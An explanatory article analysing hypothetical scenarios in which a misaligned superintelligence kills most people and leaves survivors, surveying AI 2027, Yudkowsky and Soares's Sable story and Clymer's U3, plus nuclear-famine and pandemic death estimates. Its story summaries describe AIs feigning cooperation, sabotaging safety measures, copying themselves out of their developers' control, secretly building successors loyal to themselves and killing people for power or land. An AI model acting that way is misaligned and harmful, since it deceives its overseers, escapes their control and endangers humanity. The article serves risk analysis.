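# AI catastrophe with survivors: scenarios in which a superintelligence kills most people and leaves the rest

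## What does the scenario claim, and which terms does it need?

An AI catastrophe with survivors is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence kills most of humanity but not everyone. In one version, a company trains an AI that is far more capable than the best human engineers and strategists, but it pursues aims its makers never intended. It gains control of nuclear or biological weapons of kinds that already exist and uses them, killing most people within months. By then the AI has machines that can mine, smelt and repair one another without human help, and it sends them to the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter. On Earth, tens of millions of people, most of them far from big cities, go on farming and fishing, and the AI does not return to kill them or give them orders.

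Most public argument about AI and mass death concerns scenarios in which nobody survives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that in September 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that rogue superintelligent systems could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. The survivor scenario departs from that prediction at particular points, and it is hard to judge without considering each of them separately.

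### Five claims in one story

Told in one breath, the story sounds like a single event. It contains at least five claims:

1. The AI gains the means to kill billions of people.
2. The killing stops short of everyone.
3. The AI can keep running without people.
4. It moves its activity off Earth.
5. It neither returns to finish the survivors nor rules them.

An AI could have the means to kill billions of people without the ability to operate without them, or the reverse. It might control an arsenal while human crews still run the power stations it depends on, or it might own automatic mines and factories but no weapons. An AI that kills its own repair crews soon stops working, so one that plans ahead would wait until it had self-sufficient industry, meaning machines that can power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. A reckless or mistaken AI might not wait, in which case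 most people would die and the AI would stop working too.

The move to the asteroid belt depends on self-sufficient industry, since there are no human technicians there to repair anything. But an AI with such an industry could just as well stay on Earth, or expand in both places at once.

Ability and motive also need separate arguments. When researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, studied whether AI could wipe out humanity, they deliberately left motive out. One of them explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried. Findings of this kind can help show how an AI could kill people and how far the killing could reach, but not whether it would leave survivors in peace.

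An attack could leave survivors because the weapons cannot reach everybody, or because the AI could kill the rest and does not bother to. Limits on weapons fit well with an attack that uses existing arsenals. They fit less well with the later part of the scenario, because an AI that can build a working industry hundreds of millions of kilometres away can presumably also improve on a twentieth-century warhead, or send machines to look for the people it missed. These limits may therefore explain why some people survive the first week, but if they are still alive fifty years later, the explanation has to be the AI's aims.

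Whether anyone survives the killing and whether the AI later leaves the survivors alone both depend on those aims. Even a small reason to leave people alone makes both more likely, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If the AI instead attacked because people could threaten it, the survivors are the people it failed to kill, and it has a motive to keep watch on them. An AI with its factories among the asteroids competes less for land and sunlight on Earth, which helps the survivors a little, but distance alone gives it no reason to stay away.

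Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, distinguishes three reasons people might die. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. They might also do so as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. Or they might actively want people dead, or altered so much that it amounts to death. The scenario's weakness is that the nuclear or biological attack is only a killing for power, so the industrial expansion could still kill those who survive it.

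AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* mainly objects to the survivor story on the grounds that an AI's industrial expansion would kill whoever was left, through waste heat or by covering the Earth with infrastructure. The article grants that people in remote and harsh places might outlast a nuclear or biological strike, and that an AI might not hunt them down. But while a nuclear explosion is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic by antibodies, an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. The article also lists exceptions: nobody builds a superintelligence, people align it, control it or stop its attempt partway, or it ends up caring about humans just a little, perhaps through some kind of deal. The asteroid belt has been proposed as another exception, in which the AI expands there instead of on Earth.

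### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. Nobody has built one yet. A *misaligned* AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, whether or not it is hostile to people. Greenblatt's definition also requires that no other group of humans controls the AI, which excludes a dictator who steals a system and orders it to commit a massacre.

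*AI takeover* means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not anyone dies. Greenblatt excludes power that AIs buy in deals they largely honour. *Disempowerment* means that people are alive but have no lasting say over what happens to them or the world. It can happen without violence. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, describes a gradual form in which even an obedient superintelligence becomes too fast and complicated for anyone to direct meaningfully. As a utilitarian, Robins does not object to this so long as the AI treats people well, but he concedes that those who value human autonomy for its own sake will see it differently.

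A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, often defined in forecasting surveys as at least 10% within five years. *Extinction* leaves no humans at all, although some surveys count a population below 5,000 as extinct. In a *survivor scenario*, AI kills most people but a population persists. The death toll could be almost anything from just over half of humanity to just short of extinction. If 99% of some eight billion people died, about 80 million would remain, close to the population of Germany today. If 99.9% died, eight million would remain.

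Greenblatt counts a takeover as extinction if it causes every human to be dead within 300 years. By that definition, a takeover that left survivors would still count if they gradually died out over the next two centuries in a ruined climate.

### Existential catastrophe with millions alive

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, which appears in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An outcome that leaves survivors can meet the second condition.

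A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) sorted such risks into four classes, one of which is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. For instance, civilisation might collapse and never recover. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the value it could have. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes permanently wrong. One of Bostrom's examples is close to the survivor story. In it, a small human population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. He counts this as an existential catastrophe if nothing reverses it.

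The asteroid story is harder to classify. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, and a superintelligence built on Earth would seem to qualify. If it does, "humanity" could reach technological maturity through the AI in the asteroid belt, even while the farmers and fishers stagnate forever. The outcome would then be a flawed realization, and how badly flawed would depend on what the AI does there.

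Greaves (2023) raises much the same issue in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans with machines need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines are intelligent and sentient, or if they create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. People who tell the survivor story usually assume that the AI fills space with something of no value to anyone. Under that assumption, the scenario is an existential catastrophe, but the assumption does not follow from the deaths on Earth.

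Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives a shorter definition of existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes three outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilisation and no way to rebuild it, and a world whose civilisation is locked into a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, his example was a catastrophe that ruins the environment and permanently reduces people to foraging. The book excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, because people might recover from them. By this test, the death toll matters less than whether the survivors' descendants can ever recover. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, uses the same test. It counts a collapse of civilisation as existential only if the collapse is global and irreversible, and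 classes a reversible global collapse as merely a global catastrophe.

People living through a catastrophe would find it hard to tell whether it is irreversible. Greaves imagines an evaluator who, shortly after a totalitarian regime takes over the world, cannot be sure that the regime will last. If "existential catastrophe" is defined by the value an event actually destroys, the evaluator does not yet know whether one has happened. Survivors of an AI attack would face the same uncertainty, perhaps for centuries. Greaves goes on to explore an alternative definition based on the *expected* value of the future. One attraction of it is that people could use the term as soon as their prospects collapsed.

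The survivor scenario differs in an important way from the 99% case in a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years and a surviving 1% could still have nearly all of human history ahead of it. This is less reassuring for the survivor scenario, because nobody controls the rest of the solar system after Parfit's war. If an AI does, the survivors may be numerous and healthy and still have only what the AI has no use for.

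### Where the story sits among other outcomes

Two questions sort most of these outcomes: how many people die, and whether humans control their own future afterwards.

| | Humans in control | Humans not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Few dead** | AI stays under human direction, or people stop a rogue system early | Peaceful takeover, including gradual disempowerment |
| **Most dead** | Global catastrophe with a chance of recovery, for instance if the AI breaks down after its attack | The survivor scenario |
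| **All dead** | Not possible | Extinction |

The survivor scenario fits its cell a little imperfectly. The survivors take no orders, and they would govern their own villages and perhaps their own states, but only while the AI had no use for the Earth, and they could not prevent it from changing course. This is disempowerment in the sense given above because they have no lasting say. If the AI left for another star and never came back, the outcome would move one column to the left and become a global catastrophe from which people might in time recover.

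The meaning of a forecast depends on which outcomes it covers. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often given without a definition or a date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It reports two estimates that look comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The survivor scenario would surely count as the outcome Amodei describes, but not as the extinction in Hinton's estimate.

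*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most people within ten years of powerful AI, and for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future. A survivor scenario would count towards the first two, and towards the third only if nobody could repair the damage.

The value of recovery and preparation also depends on which outcome in the grid occurs. Stores of food and seed, hand tools and printed manuals could save many lives if most people die and the AI leaves the rest alone. They are useless against extinction, and they would do little for people under an AI that decides what they may build. Preventing a takeover guards against every outcome in the right-hand column. Greenblatt doubts that even wide disagreement about how many would die should change much of what people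 do now, and he notes that survivors of a takeover would be disempowered anyway.

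## Where has the story been told, and what becomes of the survivors?

Three stories published in 2025 describe how a misaligned AI could take over and kill most or all of humanity. None ends with the AI gone and a remnant of people living undisturbed on Earth, as in the survivor scenario. The idea that machines would move to the asteroid belt is older, and the writers who developed it did not have the machines massacre people first.

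### Three takeover stories and their purposes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call their goal "predictive accuracy", though they also describe the task as impossible. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that the company's safety researchers distrust. Everybody dies in the "race" ending, where the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, while humans keep control in the "slowdown" ending, where it votes 6–4 to slow down.

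Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story about an AI called Sable in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose the plot because it is "plausible and easy to write", and that they expect the real future to be much stranger. They think ten stories or a hundred might have been more convincing, since they claim that almost every path ends in the same place. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, they present only the ending as a prediction. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program so much stronger than any human player that it is easy to predict who will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

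In the third story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines a takeover that starts with the AI models of early 2025. An AI-generated abstract on a bibliographic website describes the story as a plausible near-term scenario.

A story's purpose affects what a reader can infer from it about survivors. *AI 2027* is meant as a best guess, so a critic who showed that drones could not find every submarine would have found an error in it. Showing that Sable's plan would fail would not give Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to expect survivors, because they think another plan would have worked. They base their case on the arguments in the first part of their book, so the Sable story is weak evidence either way.

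### How the AIs gain power

In all three stories the AI seems helpful until people can no longer stop it. Clymer's AI, U3, appears cooperative while it secretly takes control of its developer's infrastructure, sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain asks an AI called Agent-4 to design its own successor. Agent-4 does not share the company's aims, so it secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and military leaders. *AI 2027* deliberately does not give it the power to talk anyone into anything, so it relies on ordinary lobbying, good advice and American fear of China. The resulting arms race gives it factories, which produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1,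 replaces them both. Governments believe Consensus-1 will serve the two nations, but it has inherited the aims of the two AIs.

Sable starts with much less. It steals a copy of itself from its developer, a fictional company called Galvanic, and runs the copy on 2,000 graphics processors obtained through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Other copies earn money by posing as remote freelancers. But Sable cannot yet replace the human workers it depends on, and it cannot reach some military laboratories that might build a rival AI.

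These differences determine when each AI can kill people without putting itself at risk. Consensus-1 waits until robots can do everything. Its predecessor, Agent-5, is also patient, and *AI 2027* explains why in a footnote. Starting to colonise space a few years late would only slightly reduce what it could eventually reach, whereas a rash move might let humans, who still have nuclear weapons, stop it permanently. Sable cannot wait, and has to weaken humanity while keeping the technicians who run its data centres. U3 prepares hidden industrial bases and recruits human collaborators, which suggests that it can do without most people but perhaps not all of them.

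### Who dies, and who is left

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. The AI Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then finds people too much of an impediment and releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

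These are the people one might expect to outlast such an attack, but they survive only until the drones arrive. Consensus-1 kills them because it wants the land, not out of fear, since everyone in the story knows by then that the AIs could overpower humanity. This is closer to Ryan Greenblatt's category of deaths from industrial expansion than to killing for power, although the AI does it deliberately.

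Two features of the ending make the number of survivors unclear. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". *AI 2027* adds in a footnote, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." Someone who thinks a stored scan preserves a person might agree, but nobody in the story has revived one by 2035, and a scan that stays in storage has no experiences and makes no decisions. The AI also breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of whatever it does. *AI 2027* says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They are hardly survivors in any sense people today would hope for, since the AI has designed them to want what it provides.

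Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers the killing a weak point of the scenario. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he calls it "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes" and asks what would happen if both sides had AI superpowers instead of just one. His objection is strongest if people have capable AIs of their own that are willing to defend them. In the race ending they have none, because the American and Chinese systems have already made their deal against humanity. So the disagreement is partly about biology and partly about whether one AI, or one alliance of AIs, could gain a monopoly on these capabilities.

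Sable kills more slowly. In SuperSummary's account, it causes a pandemic, and because its copies design the treatments victims need, it can choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and humanoid robots replace the dead. The disease keeps returning, and for a time a dwindling population maintains the world's infrastructure alongside the machines.

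At that point the story is an AI catastrophe with survivors, and a fairly mild one for the genre, since most people are alive after the first six months. But three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself, becomes a superintelligence and soon develops molecular machines that make both human workers and ordinary robots obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably then kill the remaining people outright. If it did not, they would die when it boiled the oceans to cool its reactors, covered the farmland with solar collectors or blocked the sunlight with a swarm of panels around the sun. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call this "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible".

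Clymer's story is the only one of the three that leaves people alive at the end. The AI, U3, uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases that cause a global collapse. It outpaces what is left of human governments and, according to the abstract, "confines the few human survivors to managed environments". Confinement could mean anything from a comfortable reserve to a prison, and the abstract doesn't give the number of survivors or a reason for keeping them. As in the survivor scenario, most people die and a few live, but in Clymer's story the AI stays and rules.

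In some stories, the AI does not succeed either. In *Dateline*, Wood (2024) describes a future in which humans are gone by 2036. The narrator is an AI that escaped the destruction only because it was cut off from other electronics. Its power supply is failing, and it expects to shut down soon. Earlier in the story, a human group uses an AI to create a disease that kills nearly a billion people before scientists find an antidote. Wood calls the story a "self-unfulfilling scenario", meaning he wrote it so that people would prevent the future it describes. Most of humanity survives the pandemic, but a human group caused it, so it is little evidence of what an AI with its own aims would do to the people it failed to kill.

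### Where the AIs go

After the killing in *AI 2027*, robots spread through the solar system. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the sun. The Earth's surface now holds data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable goes further and turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes bound for other stars. They wrote this ending partly to convey that they think the stakes extend well beyond one planet. In the abstract of Clymer's story, U3 secures its dominance over Earth, and there is no mention of space.

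A footnote in *AI 2027* comes closer to the asteroid story than any of the endings do. In it, the AI goes into space for resources, and if Earth is special to Agent-4 and must be preserved, the material can come from Mercury, the asteroids and elsewhere. A reader could take this as allowing a different ending, with Earth intact and some people still on it.

Consensus-1, though, kills people because they are in the way of its expansion on Earth. If the rewritten version valued the Earth as it was and got its metal from asteroids, its factories would need less human land, and it would lose most of its reason to attack. It would need another motive, such as fear of interference, and would have to attack earlier, while people could still threaten it. An AI that preserved the Earth might still not preserve the people, since it could value the oceans and forests and regard humans as a nuisance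 to both.

### The older idea that machines would emigrate

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, had described a move to the asteroid belt thirty years earlier. Platt (1995) profiled him for *Wired* in *Superhumanism*, and Elon University's database of predictions has a long extract. Moravec expected that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a text on his website, he predicted that robots would surpass humanity "in mind and body" within about fifty years, after four generations of about a decade each.

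In Platt's article, companies send the robots into space to save money. Robots need no air, are not disoriented by weightlessness and are easy to shield from radiation. The asteroid belt has vast mineral resources and no regulations on pollution, noise or safety. A company would need to send only a small "seed colony", because the robots could use local ore and solar energy to build everything else, including copies of themselves. They would drop their products to Earth or radio back the results of research too hazardous to do there. They would still be working for corporations that humans control.

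The trouble starts when one of these companies goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The result, Moravec told Platt, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines compete for material and sunlight until they have used up everything within reach. He thought they would rarely go to war with each other, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Meanwhile, the humans on Earth live in comfortable retirement on the robots' labour.

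In this version the machines leave before they become dangerous, whereas in the survivor scenario they kill billions of people first and then leave. The survivor scenario also relies on the machines staying away, which Moravec did not expect. According to an abstract of Platt's article, their civilisation would eventually subsume the Earth. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec wrote of intelligent machines that "space will be theirs", but he also expected the undeveloped frontier to shrink as they grew, so that their success would depend increasingly on making better use of matter already within reach. If he was right, an untouched Earth might become more attractive to them over time.

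Elon University credits Moravec's book *Mind Children* with predicting the extinction of humans, but he thought the end of humanity in its present form was desirable because people could become something greater. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair* describes the "Exes", Moravec's name for post-biological humans with vastly enlarged minds who would live in space in strange robotic bodies. Some of those leaving Earth would therefore be former people, whereas in the survivor scenario only machines leave.

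The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a simpler argument, based on resources. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he predicted at the AI for Good Global Summit that AIs would realise that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space". The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. In a 2016 talk quoted in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he said that by 2050 there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt, and that a few million years later AI would have colonised the galaxy. "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok," he added.

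The argument gives machines a good reason to go into space, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to leave the Earth alone. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber himself describes many AIs with different goals, often in partial conflict with those of humans, and expects physical resources to determine which goals spread. The survivors, by which he means the winners of this competition and not necessarily humans, would decide afterwards which values had been "good", since only survivors can promote their values. Even if most of the AIs ignored the Earth, a single AI with a use for it could endanger the people living there.

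None of these writers combines a mass killing with a departure for the asteroid belt that leaves people alive on Earth. The survivor story combines a war and a plague that resemble Clymer's with a destination taken from Moravec and Schmidhuber. Some people in online discussions of takeover hope that machines in the belt would have no reason to bother people on Earth, but these three writers give that hope little support.

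| Story | How the AI gains power | Deaths | Who remains | Where the machines go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Feigned cooperation, then a war it provokes | Most people | A few, in confinement | U3 dominates the Earth |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Political trust, then a robot economy | Everyone | Brain scans and bred human-like creatures | Throughout the solar system, including Earth |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as SuperSummary retells them | Theft, influence and a pandemic | 10% in six months, everyone in the end | Nobody | Throughout the solar system and on to other stars |
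| Moravec, as Platt presents him | Companies send robots to space and lose control of them | No mass killing | Humans in their present form, until the machines absorb the Earth | Asteroid belt, later Earth as well |
| Schmidhuber, as Futurism quotes him | AIs set their own goals | No mass killing | Humans, in a minor role | Asteroid belt, then the galaxy |

### By choice, by neglect or by failure

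Clymer's survivors are alive because U3 chooses to confine them when it could presumably kill them. The workers in the Sable story also depend on the AI's choice, since it decides who gets treatment. An AI can choose to keep many people alive, but it can also change its mind, as Sable does as soon as it no longer needs the workers' labour. If U3 has some lasting reason to keep people, Clymer's survivors are safer than Sable's workers, but they are no freer.

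The people in the bunkers and submarines of *AI 2027* survive the first attack because it doesn't reach them. If Buterin is right about the difficulty of killing everyone, many more people would survive. They would still face the same AI, with its robot economy intact, so their chances depend on whether it keeps trying to kill them. They could survive longer if the AI itself broke down, like the dying narrator in Wood's story.

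Neglect is the explanation that the survivor scenario needs for the years after the attack, and it is missing from all three takeover stories. It appears in Moravec and Schmidhuber, whose machines are busy elsewhere, but they have not just tried to kill everyone. An AI that takes control and then simply loses interest is also missing from the exceptions listed in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*

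Yudkowsky and Soares are dismissive of all these possibilities. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they imagine a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave them merely paralysed, but that is no reason to drink it. The warning is sensible, but it does not show that survival is as unlikely as a miracle cure. They also invite doubters to write their own stories in similar detail, and warn that optimistic ones tend to feature an AI that is unrealistically powerless or easy to align. The asteroid story instead needs a reason why an AI that considered people worth killing in the first month no longer considers the rest worth looking for in the second.

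## Could nuclear weapons or disease kill most people but not all?

The survivor scenario begins with an attack that kills billions of people and leaves millions alive. Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon came closest to testing that step in their report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), but they asked whether an AI could kill everyone.

Vermeer and his colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered across the planet. They looked for a convincing counterexample in nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that only a scenario in which everyone died would have counted, not a global catastrophe or a collapse of society.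 A weapon that fails their test may therefore still be able to kill most people but not all.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. For disease, the team could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. The climate case most challenged the team's hypothesis. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and the team concluded that enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat", although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. An AI that fully succeeded would leave no survivors, but it would have to hide industrial production on a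 vast scale from international monitoring.

The team also listed four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. It would have to aim for extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to carry out its plan. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally.

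Killing most people requires less than killing everyone. An AI could do it without wanting extinction, for instance if it only wanted to stop people from interfering with it. It could also do it even if it couldn't outlast its human maintainers, though it would then never reach the asteroid belt.

### Blasts and famine

A nuclear war would kill people in two main ways. The explosions and the fires they start would kill many within days. Smoke from the burning cities could then rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, cooling the climate so much that harvests failed even in countries that were not bombed. The extreme form of this cooling is usually called nuclear winter.

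In 2022, researchers combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate both kinds of death for wars of different sizes. The first five rows below cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war involving the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

| Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
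|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, hunger kills nearly fifteen times as many people as the bombs do. The air over the world's farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and three to four years after the war the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. Even the smallest war cuts crop calories by 7%, which would be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961.

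By these figures, between 1.0 and 1.4 billion people would survive the largest war to the end of its second year. The estimate is a range because the models do not subtract the people killed by the bombs before counting the hungry, so some people may be counted twice. The models use the 2010 population of the countries they cover, which was 6.7 billion. If the same proportions held for today's 8.2 billion, between 1.2 and 1.7 billion people would survive, more than were alive in 1800.

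Some people would survive a nuclear war because the famine would be uneven. Soot would spread around the planet, but the cooling would do the most damage to farming in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Radioactive contamination would fall mainly near the explosions. In the largest war, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia could do much better because its wheat would hold up well in the cooler weather. New Zealand would also suffer less than most places. Both would probably receive large numbers of refugees.

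The number of deaths also depends on how governments and people use the remaining food. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that stored food is gone by the end of the first year, and that each country then gives full rations to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Under these assumptions, 2.5 billion people starve after a medium-sized war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. In the same models, there would be enough food for everybody if people shared it equally across the world, ate the crops they now feed to animals and wasted none of it, though nobody expects sharing on that scale.

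Other omissions could make the figures too high or too low. The models leave out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, which could save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase deaths. The wars they model are between governments that could, at least in principle, organise rationing afterwards. Rationing would be much harder if an AI were still interfering with communications and transport.

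### How high would the smoke rise?

The famine estimates assume that a certain amount of soot has already reached the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about whether that much would get there. Rain and contact with the ground remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups' predictions of how such a war would affect the climate. Mills and colleagues, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Colorado and Rutgers University, predicted a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found smaller effects and no nuclear winter. The groups made different assumptions about what kind of fire would follow an explosion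 over a dense city and how much soot it would produce.

The Los Alamos group argues that a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive a powerful column of hot air upwards, is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so much of them is concrete. They also say their simulation favoured the other side by assuming that all the fuel that burned turned into soot. Their critics reply that the group simulated dry smoke. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which lifts the smoke further. In later simulations that included moisture, a firestorm's smoke rose much higher, and a relative humidity of about 50% was enough for soot to reach the stratosphere. This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, but only if firestorms form, which the two sides also dispute.

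Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found severe cooling, while critics have tended to come from the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. If cooling is severe, even a successful first strike could starve the country that launched it, which is awkward for institutions whose strategy depends on being able to strike first. Ross does not regard either side as politically neutral, but an institution's interests are not evidence about how high smoke would rise. He also complains that the weapons laboratories have far more resources than the universities and do not collaborate with them, so the two sides have not agreed on shared assumptions to test.

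The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by a committee of scientists, requested by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout because its task excluded it, and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It traced the effects from the explosions through fires, smoke, climate and crops to human society, and found that uncertainty builds up at each step. The uncertainty is relatively large for the fires and their emissions, and for how people would respond. Ross notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies it found more credible. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

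The committee criticised some earlier models of nuclear war for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when it thought about half was more realistic. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while the estimate of 5.3 billion hungry people assumes 4,400. These are sensible reasons to expect fewer deaths in a war between governments, but they are less reassuring about an AI because they rest on how military commanders would behave. An attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would have no obvious reason to hold half the weapons back.

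Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and still concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would most likely not kill everyone. People are too numerous and too spread out to all be hit directly. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires could not produce as much ash as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. These are limits on the weapons themselves, so they hold however clever the attacker is, as long as it uses only existing weapons.

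The dispute about smoke is therefore more about whether most people would die than whether anyone would survive. If little soot reaches the stratosphere, the largest war in the table kills about 360 million people directly, or 5% of the population. That would be the worst disaster in history by far, but below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The breakdown of trade and medicine would add to the death toll, perhaps by a lot. If the high estimates are right, around 80% of people die. A nuclear version of the survivor scenario is possible only if those estimates are roughly right.

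The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health takes a darker view than RAND. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission examined 17 threats and found "extinction potential" this century in two of them, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, though the journal's editors call the likelihood of both low. The commission stresses that a nuclear famine would affect all regions, including those far from the fighting. The crop models also show this, but a billion people still survive in them. Extinction would take a further disaster that also destroyed the places where food still grew. The published estimates support a scenario in which a nuclear attack leaves survivors much more strongly than one in which it leaves none, though *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, is right that nobody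 can rule extinction out.

### The arithmetic of a pandemic

Disease has no fixed stockpile and no blast radius, so the nuclear limits do not carry over. What matters is how many people the disease reaches and how many of those it kills. The survivors are everyone it never reaches, plus everyone who catches it and lives:

survivors = N × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − L)]

Here N is the population, u is the share of people the disease never reaches, and L is its lethality, the share of infected people who die. Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive and the disease kills 99.99% of those it infects, a hypothetical figure Vermeer also uses. If it reaches everyone, u is zero and 820,000 people live. If it misses one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people avoid infection, and the total number of survivors rises to about nine million.

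| Lethality | Reaches everyone | Misses 0.1% | Misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 827 million | 894 million |
| 99% | 82 million | 90 million | 163 million |
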